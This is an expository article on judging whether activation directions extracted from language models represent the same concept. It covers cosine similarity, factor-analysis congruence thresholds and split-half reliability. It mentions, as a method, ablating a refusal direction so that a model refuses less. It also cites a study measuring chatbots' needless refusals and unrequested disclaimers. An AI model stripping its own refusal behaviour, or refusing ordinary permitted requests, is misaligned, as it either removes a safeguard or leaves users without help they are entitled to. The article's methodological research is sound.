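# When two extracted activation directions count as the same concept

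## Activation directions and what a claim of replication says

An activation direction is a unit vector in the space of a language model's internal activations that researchers take to represent a behaviour or concept. Researchers have extracted directions for refusal, truthfulness, sentiment, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and an "evil" persona, and they use them to monitor models and steer their behaviour. An extraction needs only a few dozen to a few hundred contrasting examples, so it is easy to repeat. Researchers now have many directions for a behaviour like refusal, extracted from different prompts, by different methods and in different models. To judge whether one direction confirms another, they have to decide what "confirms" means, and it helps to know how the directions are extracted.

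### From activations to a direction

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and, at any depth, equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A residual-stream activation is the list's values for one token after one layer.

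The commonest way to get a direction out of these activations is to subtract one average from another. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness. The prompt offers a choice between 100 dollars after a week, option A, and 10 dollars now, option B. Braun runs the model on it twice, once with the answer B already filled in and once with A, and records the activation at the answer letter after layer 13. After 250 such prompts there are 250 activations for the short-sighted answer and 250 for the patient one. With $a_i^+$ for the activations on examples that show the behaviour and $a_j^-$ for those on the contrasting examples, the difference-of-means direction is

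$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} a_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} a_j^{-}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of $v$. Whatever the two sets of examples have in common (the topic, the format, the length of the prompt) should cancel in the subtraction. Whatever differs between them stays in, whether or not the researcher meant it to.

Refusal directions and persona vectors use the same formula with different examples. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) contrast 32 prompts that call for a refusal with 32 benign ones. On two of their three models, they read the activation just before the reply begins. Persona vectors use the model's own replies as examples. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026)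 prompt a model to write as an evil character and as a harmless one. A second model scores the replies, and the researchers discard those that are incoherent or out of character, then average the activations over all the generated tokens in the rest.

Steering puts the direction to use. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation $a$ at the chosen layer by

$$a + \lambda \hat v$$

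and the number $\lambda$ sets how hard to push. Some researchers add the raw difference $v$ instead. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales it to unit length first, so that the strength of the intervention does not depend on how far apart the two averages happened to lie. Even then a given strength means little outside its own model: Joad and colleagues report results at $\lambda = 100$ for Gemma-2-9B, 15 for Qwen-7B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore express the push as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. Researchers also run the operation in reverse and subtract from each activation its component along $\hat v$, which for a refusal direction makes the model refuse less. Neither intervention works uniformly. Braun counts "anti-steerable" inputs, on which the vector moves the answer the wrong way,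 and finds more of them for some behaviours than for others.

To compare two directions, nearly everyone uses the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert} = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites, and it ignores length. (Psychologists who compare factors compute the same quantity from test loadings and call it the congruence coefficient.)

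Suppose activations have only three dimensions. Two examples that show a behaviour give the activations (4, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 3), and two contrasting examples give (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0). The averages are (3, 3, 2) and (1, 1, 1), and their difference is $u$ = (2, 2, 1), with length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. A colleague repeats the extraction on new examples and gets averages of (3, 2, 4) and (1, 1, 2), so the difference is $v$ = (2, 1, 2), also of length 3. The inner product of $u$ and $v$ is 2·2 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 8. Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine of 8/9, or about .89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

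The cosine also measures how much of a step along one direction is a step along the other. If the colleague steers with a step of length 3 along $v$, the activation moves 3 × .89 = 2.67 units along $u$ and 1.37 units perpendicular to it. At a cosine of .5, the same step would move it 1.5 units along $u$ and 2.6 units perpendicular to it, so most of the movement would be in a direction that the first extraction did not pick out.

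### What can differ between two extractions

The smallest change is a fresh sample from the same source. Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 prompts of each kind from the same pools, and the average cosine between the resulting directions was .96 to .99, depending on the category of refusal. Persona vectors also depend on a sample of the model's replies, so they shift a little even if every prompt stays the same. Changing the dataset shifts the direction more. When Joad and colleagues compared directions from their training prompts with one from XSTest, a test set for exaggerated refusals, the mean cosine was .70.

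The same trait can be elicited with different wording. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three vectors for "evil" from the open model OLMo-3-7B, one from a description of a malicious man called Alex, one from dialogues in which Alex speaks, and one from short stories. The cosine similarity between each pair of vectors was below .5. The dialogues and stories also came with worked examples that the description lacked, so phrasing doesn't explain all of the difference.

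The direction also depends on the extraction method. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared difference-of-means directions with the first principal component, the axis along which the activations vary most. Across five traits in two models, the cosines between the two ranged from −.54 to +.32. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a negative cosine doesn't show that the directions are opposed. In absolute value, none of the ten cosines exceeds .54.

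An extracted direction also depends on the layer and token where it is measured. Zhao and colleagues showed how much the token can matter, and *HARC* (2026) repeats their recipe with one formula and one set of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. At the last token of the user's instruction, the difference between harmful and harmless activations gives what they call a harmfulness direction. A few tokens later, in the template text that closes the user's turn, it gives the refusal direction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares sycophancy vectors on a small Llama model and finds that those trained for a single layer are nearly at right angles to those trained for all layers together. This is not very surprising, since a vector that works alone has to produce the whole effect. But it means that two researchers who both report "the sycophancy vector" of one model may have vectors with a cosine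 near zero simply because one trained for a single layer and the other for all layers.

The remaining changes are to the model itself. One can extract the direction from an earlier training checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. In OLMo-3-7B, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a cosine of only about .3 between the persona vectors from the earliest usable checkpoint and those from the end of pretraining. One can also retrain the model from scratch with a new random seed, or switch to a model from another family, which has a different architecture and different training data, and whose activations may have a different number of coordinates.

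The word "seed" covers two of these cases. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) checks reproducibility across random seeds by rerunning its extraction on the same models. The reruns recovered the same broad families of concepts, but not the same number of vectors. The five "seeds" of Joad and colleagues are five draws of prompts. In both papers the model stays the same, so coordinate 17 is the same coordinate in each run and a cosine between the vectors makes sense. A training seed sets the random numbers with which a model starts its training, so a new seed produces a new model. The new model's coordinates need not correspond to the old one's because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one can rotate the whole residual stream along with the weights that touch it without changing the model's behaviour. A reader therefore has to check which kind of seed a paper means, since "stable across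 seeds" may describe a modest result about sampling or a strong one about training.

### Three claims under one word

A researcher who reports that a direction replicated may mean that the two vectors point the same way, which cosine similarity measures directly. The claim may instead be that the vectors have the same effect on behaviour, which takes a steering experiment to show. Or it may be that both represent the same concept, meaning that the model uses them for the same thing. Names like "refusal direction" or "evil vector" usually suggest this third claim, which is the hardest to test.

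Published claims are often of the second kind. Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that their results replicate on Apertus-8B, a model with a different tokenizer and data mix. Their evidence is mainly that vectors extracted from Apertus steer Apertus, appear early in training and stabilize, much as the OLMo-3 vectors do in OLMo-3. This is a real finding, but it does not show that the two models' "evil" vectors are alike.

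Two vectors can point in similar directions and still differ in effect, because the effect depends on how the later layers respond to them. For example, $u$ = (2, 2, 1) from earlier and $w$ = (2, 2, −1) have a cosine of 7/9, or .78, but if the later layers respond only to the third coordinate, the two vectors push behaviour in opposite directions. In real models, even vectors with a cosine of exactly 1 can differ in effect. Braun cites earlier work on Llama 2 in which a vector lost much of its power when researchers applied it far from the layer it came from. Two vectors can also agree without either of them affecting behaviour. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors from different datasets had cosines of .30 to .64 in Qwen-3.5 9B, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

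Two directions with a low cosine can also have the same effect. If the later layers read only the first two coordinates, then (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, −5) have identical effects at a cosine of .17. Venkatesh and Kurapath generalize this. When the steering vector is small, the change in the model's output is roughly a matrix times that vector. If the matrix sends some directions to zero, adding any amount of those directions to the vector has no visible effect. They conclude that a successful steering experiment cannot show which direction represents a trait. The algebra is sound as far as the approximation holds. Their experiments are less decisive because they compare the outputs under two vectors, and two vectors that both do very little would pass as equivalent.

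Joad and colleagues extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with typical cosines of .4 to .6 between them. Steering with any of the 11 made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, so some of the agreement is a ceiling effect. The reasons given for refusing differed. Refusals always cited the model's own limitations under the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, and always cited safety or ethics under the direction from requests for professional advice. The directions therefore have similar effects on how often the model refuses, but different effects on the reasons it gives.

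Because of that dependence on the measure, two directions can have the same effect without representing the same concept. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that steering along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. Judged by refusal rates alone, one result would count as a replication of the other. The researchers then asked the model, after each harmless request, whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues infer that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of the request. The evidence for this is weaker, since a refusal direction also promotes words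 like "No", which would appear whether or not the judgement had changed. The flip to "Certainly" is harder to explain away, and it is enough to show that the two directions represent different things.

A high cosine does not establish a shared concept either. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracts emotion directions from a speech model using recordings by ten speakers, and builds each direction twice, once from each half of the speakers. The two "angry" directions have a cosine of .65, while "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other have a cosine of .60. "Happy" is just as hard to tell from "surprise". Directions for different emotions look even more similar when both are built from all ten speakers, and roughly a third of that apparent similarity comes from the shared voices. One could not tell from a cosine of .60 alone whether the second direction represented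 anger in other people's voices or surprise.

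## The .85 and .95 thresholds from factor analysis

Psychologists have used the same cosine for decades to decide whether two studies of personality found the same trait. By their usual convention, a value from .85 to .94 means fair similarity, and a value above .95 means that the two results are equal. Whether these thresholds are reasonable for activation directions depends on how psychologists chose them and how well they have worked in psychology.

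### Factors, loadings and the congruence coefficient

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party". People rate how well each item describes them. In a factor analysis, the researcher looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together and treats each group as reflecting one underlying dimension, called a factor. Each item has a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly the item reflects that factor (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026, *semanticfa*). A tutorial from Stellenbosch University (2025) gives a typical example, using the answers of 919 men and 1,881 women to 25 items. The women's neuroticism factor has loadings of .80, .77, .73, .51 and .53 on the five neuroticism items, and none of its loadings on the other twenty items exceeds .23 in absolute value.

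A factor is therefore a list of loadings, one per item. A researcher who gives the same questionnaire to a second group gets a second list. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the loadings of item $i$ on the two factors, the congruence coefficient is

$$\varphi(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Cyril Burt introduced it in 1948. According to Abdi (2022), in *Congruence*, Burt's name for it was "unadjusted correlation", and the present name comes from Ledyard Tucker, whose 1951 report made it popular. An ordinary correlation is also a cosine, but one subtracts each list's mean before computing it. Burt's coefficient leaves the means in.

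In the tutorial, the men's and women's factors have congruences of .99 for conscientiousness, .98 for neuroticism, .98 for openness and .93 for agreeableness. The value for extraversion is −.92. The minus sign only means that the factor is reversed in one group, so that introverts score high. Reversing the sign of every loading in that group changes the value to .92.

A coefficient of .95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and .85 to about 32 degrees. Two factors that psychologists call equal can therefore still be about 18 degrees apart. If two steering directions have a cosine of .95, a step of length 1 along one moves the activation .95 along the other and .31 perpendicular to it. At a cosine of .85, the perpendicular part is .53.

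### How factor analysts arrived at the cut-offs

The two thresholds come from expert opinion. In an unpublished 1977 report, Haven and ten Berge used factor analysts' judgements to find how high the coefficient had to be for two factors to count as the same, and they arrived at .85. In 2006, Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge did a broader study, comparing practitioners' judgements of how similar various factors were with the calculated coefficients. They found that values from .85 to .94 corresponded to judgements of fair similarity, and concluded that two factors can be considered equal above .95.

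The cut-offs made the coefficient much easier to use, since a researcher could now decide by comparing it with a threshold. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, write that its use "rocketed" after the 2006 paper, which had 377 citations by March 2017 and 655 by May 2019. But a coefficient of .95 means only that specialists who look at the two sets of loadings will usually regard them as the same factor. It isn't the probability that the finding will hold up in a third sample, and nobody derived the .95 threshold from a theory of sampling error.

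Other cutoffs are also in use. Lovik and colleagues report general agreement that a value below .80 means the factors are different, and a "huge gray area" above it. *Reproducible analysis of disease space via principal components* cites a rule of thumb of .9. *The Main Dimensions of Sport Personality Traits* uses .75, which comes from simulations and random data, so it marks where agreement exceeds chance rather than where two factors look alike to an expert.

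| Congruence | Angle | Perpendicular part of a unit step | What the convention says |
|---|---|---|---|
| .75 | 41° | .66 | Agreement exceeds chance (*The Main Dimensions of Sport Personality Traits*) |
| .80 | 37° | .60 | Anything lower means different factors (Lovik and colleagues) |
| .85 | 32° | .53 | Fair similarity begins (Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge) |
| .90 | 26° | .44 | Good match (*Reproducible analysis of disease space via principal components*) |
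| .95 | 18° | .31 | Factors count as equal (Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge) |

The choice of analysis can also move a result across one of these thresholds. In the Stellenbosch University tutorial, rotating the women's factors to fit the men's as closely as possible raises the value for agreeableness from .93 ("fair") to .96 ("good"), using the same questionnaire answers.

### Critiques of the coefficient

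The best-known weakness of the congruence coefficient comes from not subtracting each factor's mean loading. *Measures of Invariance and Comparability in Factor Analysis for Fixed Variables* (Pinneau and Newhouse, 1964) gives an example of four items with loadings of .2, .4, .1 and .3 on one factor and .3, .2, .4 and .1 on another. The item that loads highest on each factor is among the two lowest on the other, but the congruence is still .70. Reordering the loadings can't bring it below .67, its value when the order is exactly reversed and the correlation between the two lists is −1.

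One can work out how much of the coefficient is due to the shared sign. If both lists have the same mean $m$ and the same standard deviation $s$, and the correlation between them is $r$, then

$$\varphi = \frac{m^2 + r\,s^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

For Pinneau and Newhouse's numbers, $m$ is .25 and $s^2$ is .0125, so $\varphi$ is about .83 + .17$r$. Two uncorrelated lists would have a congruence of .83. A correlation of .1 would raise it to .85, the threshold for "fair" similarity, and a correlation of .7 would raise it to .95. With loadings like these, $\varphi$ cannot take most values between 0 and 1, and both thresholds fall within the small range it can take.

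The problem is worst for the first factor of an analysis, which tends to have large positive loadings on most items. Pinneau and Newhouse expect first factors from different studies to match almost always, whatever the studies measured. Later factors have more mixed signs, but the problem still affects them. R Documentation's *Coefficient of factor congruence*, the manual page for a widely used program, compares two analyses of one set of tests. The four matching pairs have congruences of .95 to .98. The twelve non-matching pairs still have congruences of .16 to .41, even though their loadings are negatively correlated in every case. In the page's second example, different factors reach .46 to .62.

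Correlating the loadings can also mislead. Pinneau and Newhouse describe one factor with loadings from 0 to .85 and another with loadings from −.85 to .85, distributed in the same way. Correlation, which subtracts the means, matches a loading of 0 on the first factor with a loading of −.85 on the second. An item unrelated to one factor would therefore count as equivalent to an item strongly opposed to the other. Instead of comparing loadings directly, they preferred to use each set of loadings to score the same people and then correlate the two sets of scores.

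Choosing a cut-off by significance test can set it too low. Davenport examined such tests in 1990, and Lovik and colleagues report that values below .80 often come out as significant even when the factors are known to differ. This is to be expected, because a significance test can show that two lists agree more than they would by chance, and two different factors from one questionnaire often agree that much.

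Lovik and colleagues then tested the cut-offs for "same factor" in conditions that should have favoured them. They had questionnaires measuring the Big Five traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness) from 7,533 people in 4,460 Flemish families. The five factors emerge clearly from the full data. The researchers drew 1,000 samples, each with one randomly chosen member of every family, and ran a separate factor analysis on each. Two samples had on average about 70% of their people in common, because 2,028 of the families had only one participant, who was in every sample.

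In 449 of the samples, the factors came out in a different order from the first, so the researchers had to match them by their coefficients. Among pairs they counted as correct matches, the congruence ranged from .47 to .9997. Matching and non-matching pairs overlapped, and the researchers concluded that no single cut-off would work in all situations. The two groups still separated well on the whole, so the coefficient is useful for picking the best match out of five, but it is less dependable for deciding whether a given pair matches at all. The researchers advise using .95, "if any such cut-off value is really needed".

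### A coefficient that ignores signs

Part of the trouble in the Flemish data came from the signs of the loadings. Questionnaires usually include reverse-worded items, such as a statement about being quiet on an extraversion scale, and researchers normally flip the answers to these before the analysis. If one team flips them and another does not, the loadings of those items have opposite signs in the two studies, which lowers the congruence coefficient even though the factor is the same. Loadings close to zero can also change sign between samples by chance.

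Lovik and colleagues therefore propose taking the absolute value of each product in the numerator:

$$\psi(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i |x_i y_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Of about 12.5 million pairs of factors in their data, the two coefficients led to different pairings in 3,923, and the new one, $\psi$, was wrong in only one of these. Its drawback, as they point out, is that it is no longer the cosine of an angle.

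$\psi$ ignores the signs of coordinates, which makes it unsuitable for comparing activation directions. It is exactly 1 for (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, −1), which can push behaviour in opposite directions, and for (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. For two unrelated directions with thousands of coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution, $\psi$ would be about 2/π, or .64, while the cosine would be close to 0. Ignoring signs makes sense for questionnaire items, because an item's sign depends on how somebody worded it. But within one model, a coordinate's sign doesn't depend on any such choice, and adding to the coordinate is a different intervention from subtracting from it.

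One can also take the absolute value of the ordinary coefficient, as *Reproducible analysis of disease space via principal components* does. This is harmless for principal components, including activation directions that are themselves principal components, because multiplying all of a component's loadings by −1 doesn't change its meaning. But a difference-of-means direction has a sign that the researcher fixed by deciding which examples show the behaviour. If two refusal directions of this kind had a cosine of −.9, steering along one would largely undo steering along the other, and reporting .9 would hide that.

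### How research on language models uses the cut-offs

Several papers from 2026 apply the .85 and .95 thresholds to questionnaires that language models answer or read. This is close to the use factor analysts intended, but even here the thresholds need to be supplemented with other evidence.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about the habits of chatbots, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. A factor analysis of 240 of the items produced five factors. Contreras compared the first 15 runs with the last 15, using .95 as the threshold for equivalence, and got congruence values from .957 to .976 for the five factors. Both halves contain the same 25 models, however, so this comparison tests whether the factors recur when the same models answer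 again. When Contreras left out the four OpenAI models, the congruence for the verbosity factor fell to .611.

The paper also compares the models' descriptions of themselves with how 151 people rated the models' behaviour, and the average correlation was .09. For guardedness, a factor about caution and refusing, the split-half congruence was .968 and the correlation with the human ratings was −.14. A researcher who looked only at the congruence would see that the factor replicates almost perfectly, but not that its name fails to describe how the models act. Lovik and colleagues similarly warn that factors in human data may have different interpretations even when their congruence is high enough to count them as equivalent.

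Yanitski and Westbury derive personality factors without using respondents. They use a language model to turn each of 50 personality items into a vector that represents its meaning, factor-analyse the similarities between these vectors, and compare the resulting factors with those from 874,434 people's answers. The best match for openness had a congruence of .92 and the best match for agreeableness .52. They also describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms by Kojima and colleagues, in which the general factor from the wording and the general factor from people's responses had a congruence of .97, while the narrower factors diverged. Every item loaded on the general factor. If the loadings were mostly of one sign, as they usually are on a general factor, Pinneau and Newhouse's objection applies fully to the .97.

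Milano and Marocco (2026) make the most careful use of the thresholds in *Beyond Persona Prompting*. They train small additions to two open models so that each model answers a questionnaire as a person with given Big Five scores would. On 20 items held out of training, the factors from these synthetic respondents had an average congruence with the human factors of .85 for one model and .87 for the other. On a second questionnaire, both models reached about .80. By the convention, congruence is fair on the held-out items and just below fair on the second questionnaire.

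Milano and Marocco also split the human respondents at random into two halves, ran the same analysis on both, and got average congruences of .988 on the 20 items and .984 on the second questionnaire. They treat these values as a ceiling, since no synthetic sample could realistically do better. On the 20 items, the congruence of .85 between synthetic and human respondents corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, compared with about 9 degrees between the two human halves. Milano and Marocco therefore call the gap a genuine, moderate loss of structure. The .85 is also an average, and neuroticism reached only .74 to .76 on the left-out items.

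### Whether the cut-offs transfer to activations

The argument for borrowing the thresholds is that a cosine means the same thing geometrically in any space. At .95, two unit vectors share 90% of their squared length whether they have 25 coordinates or 4,096. Unrelated vectors also tend to have cosines closer to zero in higher dimensions, so two activation directions would be less likely than two short lists of loadings to reach .95 by chance. On this view, the old thresholds are, if anything, too strict for activation directions.

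The thresholds come from specialists' judgements of factor loadings, not from geometry. Each loading belongs to a readable item, so a psychologist can see that two factors both depend on items about worry and mood and conclude that they are the same trait. Nobody can do this with the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 2-7B-Chat's residual stream, which have no individual meaning. There are therefore no judgements of "fair" or "equal" similarity on which to base a threshold of .85 or .95 for activation directions.

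The missing labels also make an intermediate value harder to investigate. The Stellenbosch University tutorial recommends plotting the two groups' loadings against each other to see which items account for the difference. When two activation directions have a cosine of .92, the remaining difference is spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers. It may be noise or a second behaviour that only one dataset contained.

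Lovik and colleagues regard the congruence coefficient as valid only where each item loads highly on one factor and hardly at all on the others. Factor analysts rotate their factors to get this structure. Taking a difference of means doesn't produce it, and a single coordinate can contribute to directions for refusal, sycophancy and other concepts. The problem with one-signed loadings also has a counterpart in activations, which can share a large common component that raises the cosine between otherwise unrelated vectors, so high dimension is less of a safeguard than it seems.

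If one applies the cut-offs anyway, almost the only directions that count as the same are those extracted from new samples of the same prompts, as Joad and colleagues did for refusal. Their comparison with XSTest, at a cosine of .70, would fail, and so would most comparisons among their 11 kinds of refusal. The three "evil" vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues would count as three different concepts. Some of these verdicts may be right, but the thresholds are not evidence for them, because no one has checked what a cosine of .70 or .85 between activation directions corresponds to in practice.

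A researcher could try to supply the missing calibration by steering a model with each of two directions and asking judges whether the resulting texts express the same trait. Repeating this for many pairs could show the cosine at which judges start to say that the traits are the same. The result would probably hold only for the model and layer tested, since the effect of a given angle depends on what the later layers respond to.

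Pinneau and Newhouse's suggestion to score the same people on both factors is easier to apply to activation directions. With prompts in place of people, we can project the activation for each prompt onto both directions and compare the two lists of scores. Each list is a direction's loading profile. Because the prompts are readable, we can see which requests score differently on two refusal directions. The .85 and .95 thresholds would still be uncalibrated for these profiles, and if all the scores were positive, the cosine between the profiles would be inflated in the way Pinneau and Newhouse described.

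The split-half ceiling also carries over to activation directions, and it doesn't require a panel of judges. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* reports a split-half cosine of .65 for "angry" in its speech model, and a cosine of .60 between "angry" and "surprise". Both fall below the .85 threshold, but comparing them with each other is much more informative, because it shows that two "angry" directions extracted from separate halves of the data are barely more similar than the "angry" and "surprise" directions are.

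## How closely a direction agrees with itself when extracted again

Two directions extracted in the same way from separate samples will differ because each sample contains chance variation. Their similarity limits how similar either can be to any other direction. If a sycophancy direction has a cosine of only .66 with a repeat of itself, a cosine of .65 with someone else's sycophancy direction is about as high as one could expect. If the cosine between repeats is .98, the same .65 points to a real difference.

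### Measuring the split-half cosine

To measure this ceiling, a researcher shuffles the contrast pairs, divides them into two halves, extracts a direction from each half by the same method and computes the cosine between the two directions. A single split may give an unusually high or low cosine by chance, so the researcher repeats this with new shuffles, often a hundred times or more, and averages the results to get the split-half cosine.

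The two halves of the data must not share examples, because rerunning an extraction on the same data with a new random seed only tests whether the computation reaches the same answer each time. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits a direction that predicts which replies people prefer, using the choices of 941 users. Ten runs with different seeds produced directions with pairwise cosines of .9999. When the researchers divided the users into two groups and fitted a direction to each, the cosine was only .37, so the vector did not replicate, although the two directions still scored replies similarly, with a correlation of .92.

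When examples are split in half to extract a direction twice, related examples should stay in the same half. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) extracted sentiment directions from 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in each language, four pairs on each of 25 topics, in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. If pairs about one topic went into both halves, the halves would share that topic's vocabulary and be more alike than samples on new topics would be, so they assigned each topic to only one half. They also chose the layer using ten of the topics and measured the cosine on the other fifteen, because a layer picked for its high agreement tends to show lower agreement on new data.

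With about 30 pairs in each half, the split-half cosines in the four models were .74 to .87 for English, .59 to .76 for Hausa and .10 to .40 for Yoruba. A model can represent sentiment even when this cosine is low. In the model with a cosine of .10 for Yoruba, a classifier trained on the same layer got the sentiment of new messages right 62.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

The ceiling also depends on the extraction method. When Said and colleagues used a classifier's weights instead of the difference of means as the direction, the split-half cosine for English in one model fell from .86 to .52. Comparing a classifier's direction with a difference-of-means direction therefore requires a separate ceiling for each.

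### What determines the ceiling

For difference-of-means directions, one can work out the expected value. Suppose that the activation differences of the pairs have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. The vector $m$ is what an unlimited supply of pairs would give. The trace of $S$, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, measures how widely the pairs scatter around $m$. Averaging $n$ independent pairs gives $v = m + e$, where the error $e$ is zero on average and has an expected squared length of $\mathrm{tr}(S)/n$. (*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) contains a short proof.)

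A second sample gives $v' = m + e'$. The two errors are independent, so on average they contribute nothing to the inner product, but they do make both vectors longer:

$$\mathbb{E}[v \cdot v'] = \lVert m\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert v\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert v'\rVert^2 = \lVert m\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{n}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\cos(v, v') \approx \frac{1}{1 + t/n}, \qquad t = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{\lVert m\rVert^2}$$

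The number $t$ is the scatter of the pairs relative to the size of the average difference. It is also the number of pairs at which the cosine reaches .5. In a comparison between $v$ and the true direction $m$, only one of the two vectors contains noise, so the cosine is the square root of the previous one:

$$\cos(v, m) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + t/n}}$$

Suppose two directions from separate samples of 32 pairs have a cosine of .95. Then $t/32$ is 1/.95 − 1, or .053, and $t$ is about 1.7. Each direction has a cosine of about .975 with the true direction. With 128 pairs per sample, the expected cosine between the two directions would be 1/(1 + 1.7/128), or .987.

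One can also skip $t$ and go straight from one sample size to another. If the cosine is $r$ at some sample size, then at twice that size it is

$$r_2 = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

Test theorists know this as the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when its length doubles. For $K$ times the data, the formula is $Kr/(1 + (K-1)r)$. In the example, doubling from 32 to 64 pairs raises .95 to .974, and doubling again gives .987. Splitting a dataset gives the cosine for only half the data, but researchers usually publish the direction extracted from all of it, so the formula is useful for estimating the cosine at the full size.

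The derivation approximates the average of a ratio by the ratio of two averages. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tested this approximation in simulations with 64 to 4,096 dimensions and found errors of at most .0015. The approximation also held for refusal directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Directions extracted from separate samples of 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts had cosines of .979 to .994 across the six layers tested, and the formula was within .0008 at every layer. These cosines correspond to values of $t$ between about .8 and 2.8. Because the prompts are not paired, the sum of the two groups' variances replaces $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ here.

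Estimating $t$ from one sample, without splitting it, requires first subtracting $\mathrm{tr}(S)/n$ from the squared length of $v$, because noise makes $v$ longer than $m$. Varshney simulated two cases with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples of each kind. The true distances between the group means were 3.0 and 0.5 standard deviations. The uncorrected estimates were 5.0 and 4.0, and the corrected ones were 2.99 and 0.44. Without the correction, a dataset with hardly any signal would seem to have a fairly high ceiling.

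A small $t$ is also a good sign for steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio that is in effect $1/t$. They built artificial activations around a known direction and found that the ratio had a rank correlation of .91 with the cosine between the extracted and known directions. Across six language models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of .76 with how strongly steering shifted the models' answers. Their ratio adds the variances of the two groups even when the examples are paired. If the two members of a pair share a prompt, some of that variation cancels in the difference, so the true $t$ is smaller than the value implied by their ratio.

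### How many pairs are enough

Braun measured how quickly steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat converge as more pairs are used, with the same layer and prompt format as in the short-sightedness example. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. Braun then drew 25 random samples of 15 pairs from the 500, computed a vector from each sample and took its cosine with the reference, and repeated this with samples of 30 pairs, 45 pairs and so on up to 150. For most behaviours, the average cosine was above .9 with 100 pairs and above .95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, and used 250 in the other experiments.

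These figures are higher than a comparison between separate samples would give, because Braun drew the smaller samples from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A subset of 150 makes up 30% of the reference, so the two vectors share some of their error. If the subset has $n$ pairs and the reference has $N$, the expected cosine is

$$\cos(v_n, v_N) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + t/N}{1 + t/n}}$$

For a behaviour that only just reaches .95 with 150 pairs, this gives a $t$ of about 24. A vector from 150 pairs would have a cosine of about .91 with a reference from 500 new pairs, and about .86 with a vector from 150 new pairs. At Braun's usual 250 pairs, two independent vectors would have a cosine of about .91. Most of the behaviours did better than this borderline case, by varying amounts, and the ones that were easier to steer converged faster.

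The overlap matters most when the data are poor. If the pairs contained no common direction, the formula would still give $\sqrt{150/500}$, or .55. The same bias arises in neuroscience. With the 61 participants in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), comparing each person's brain responses with a group average that includes that person would produce a correlation of about .13 from pure noise.

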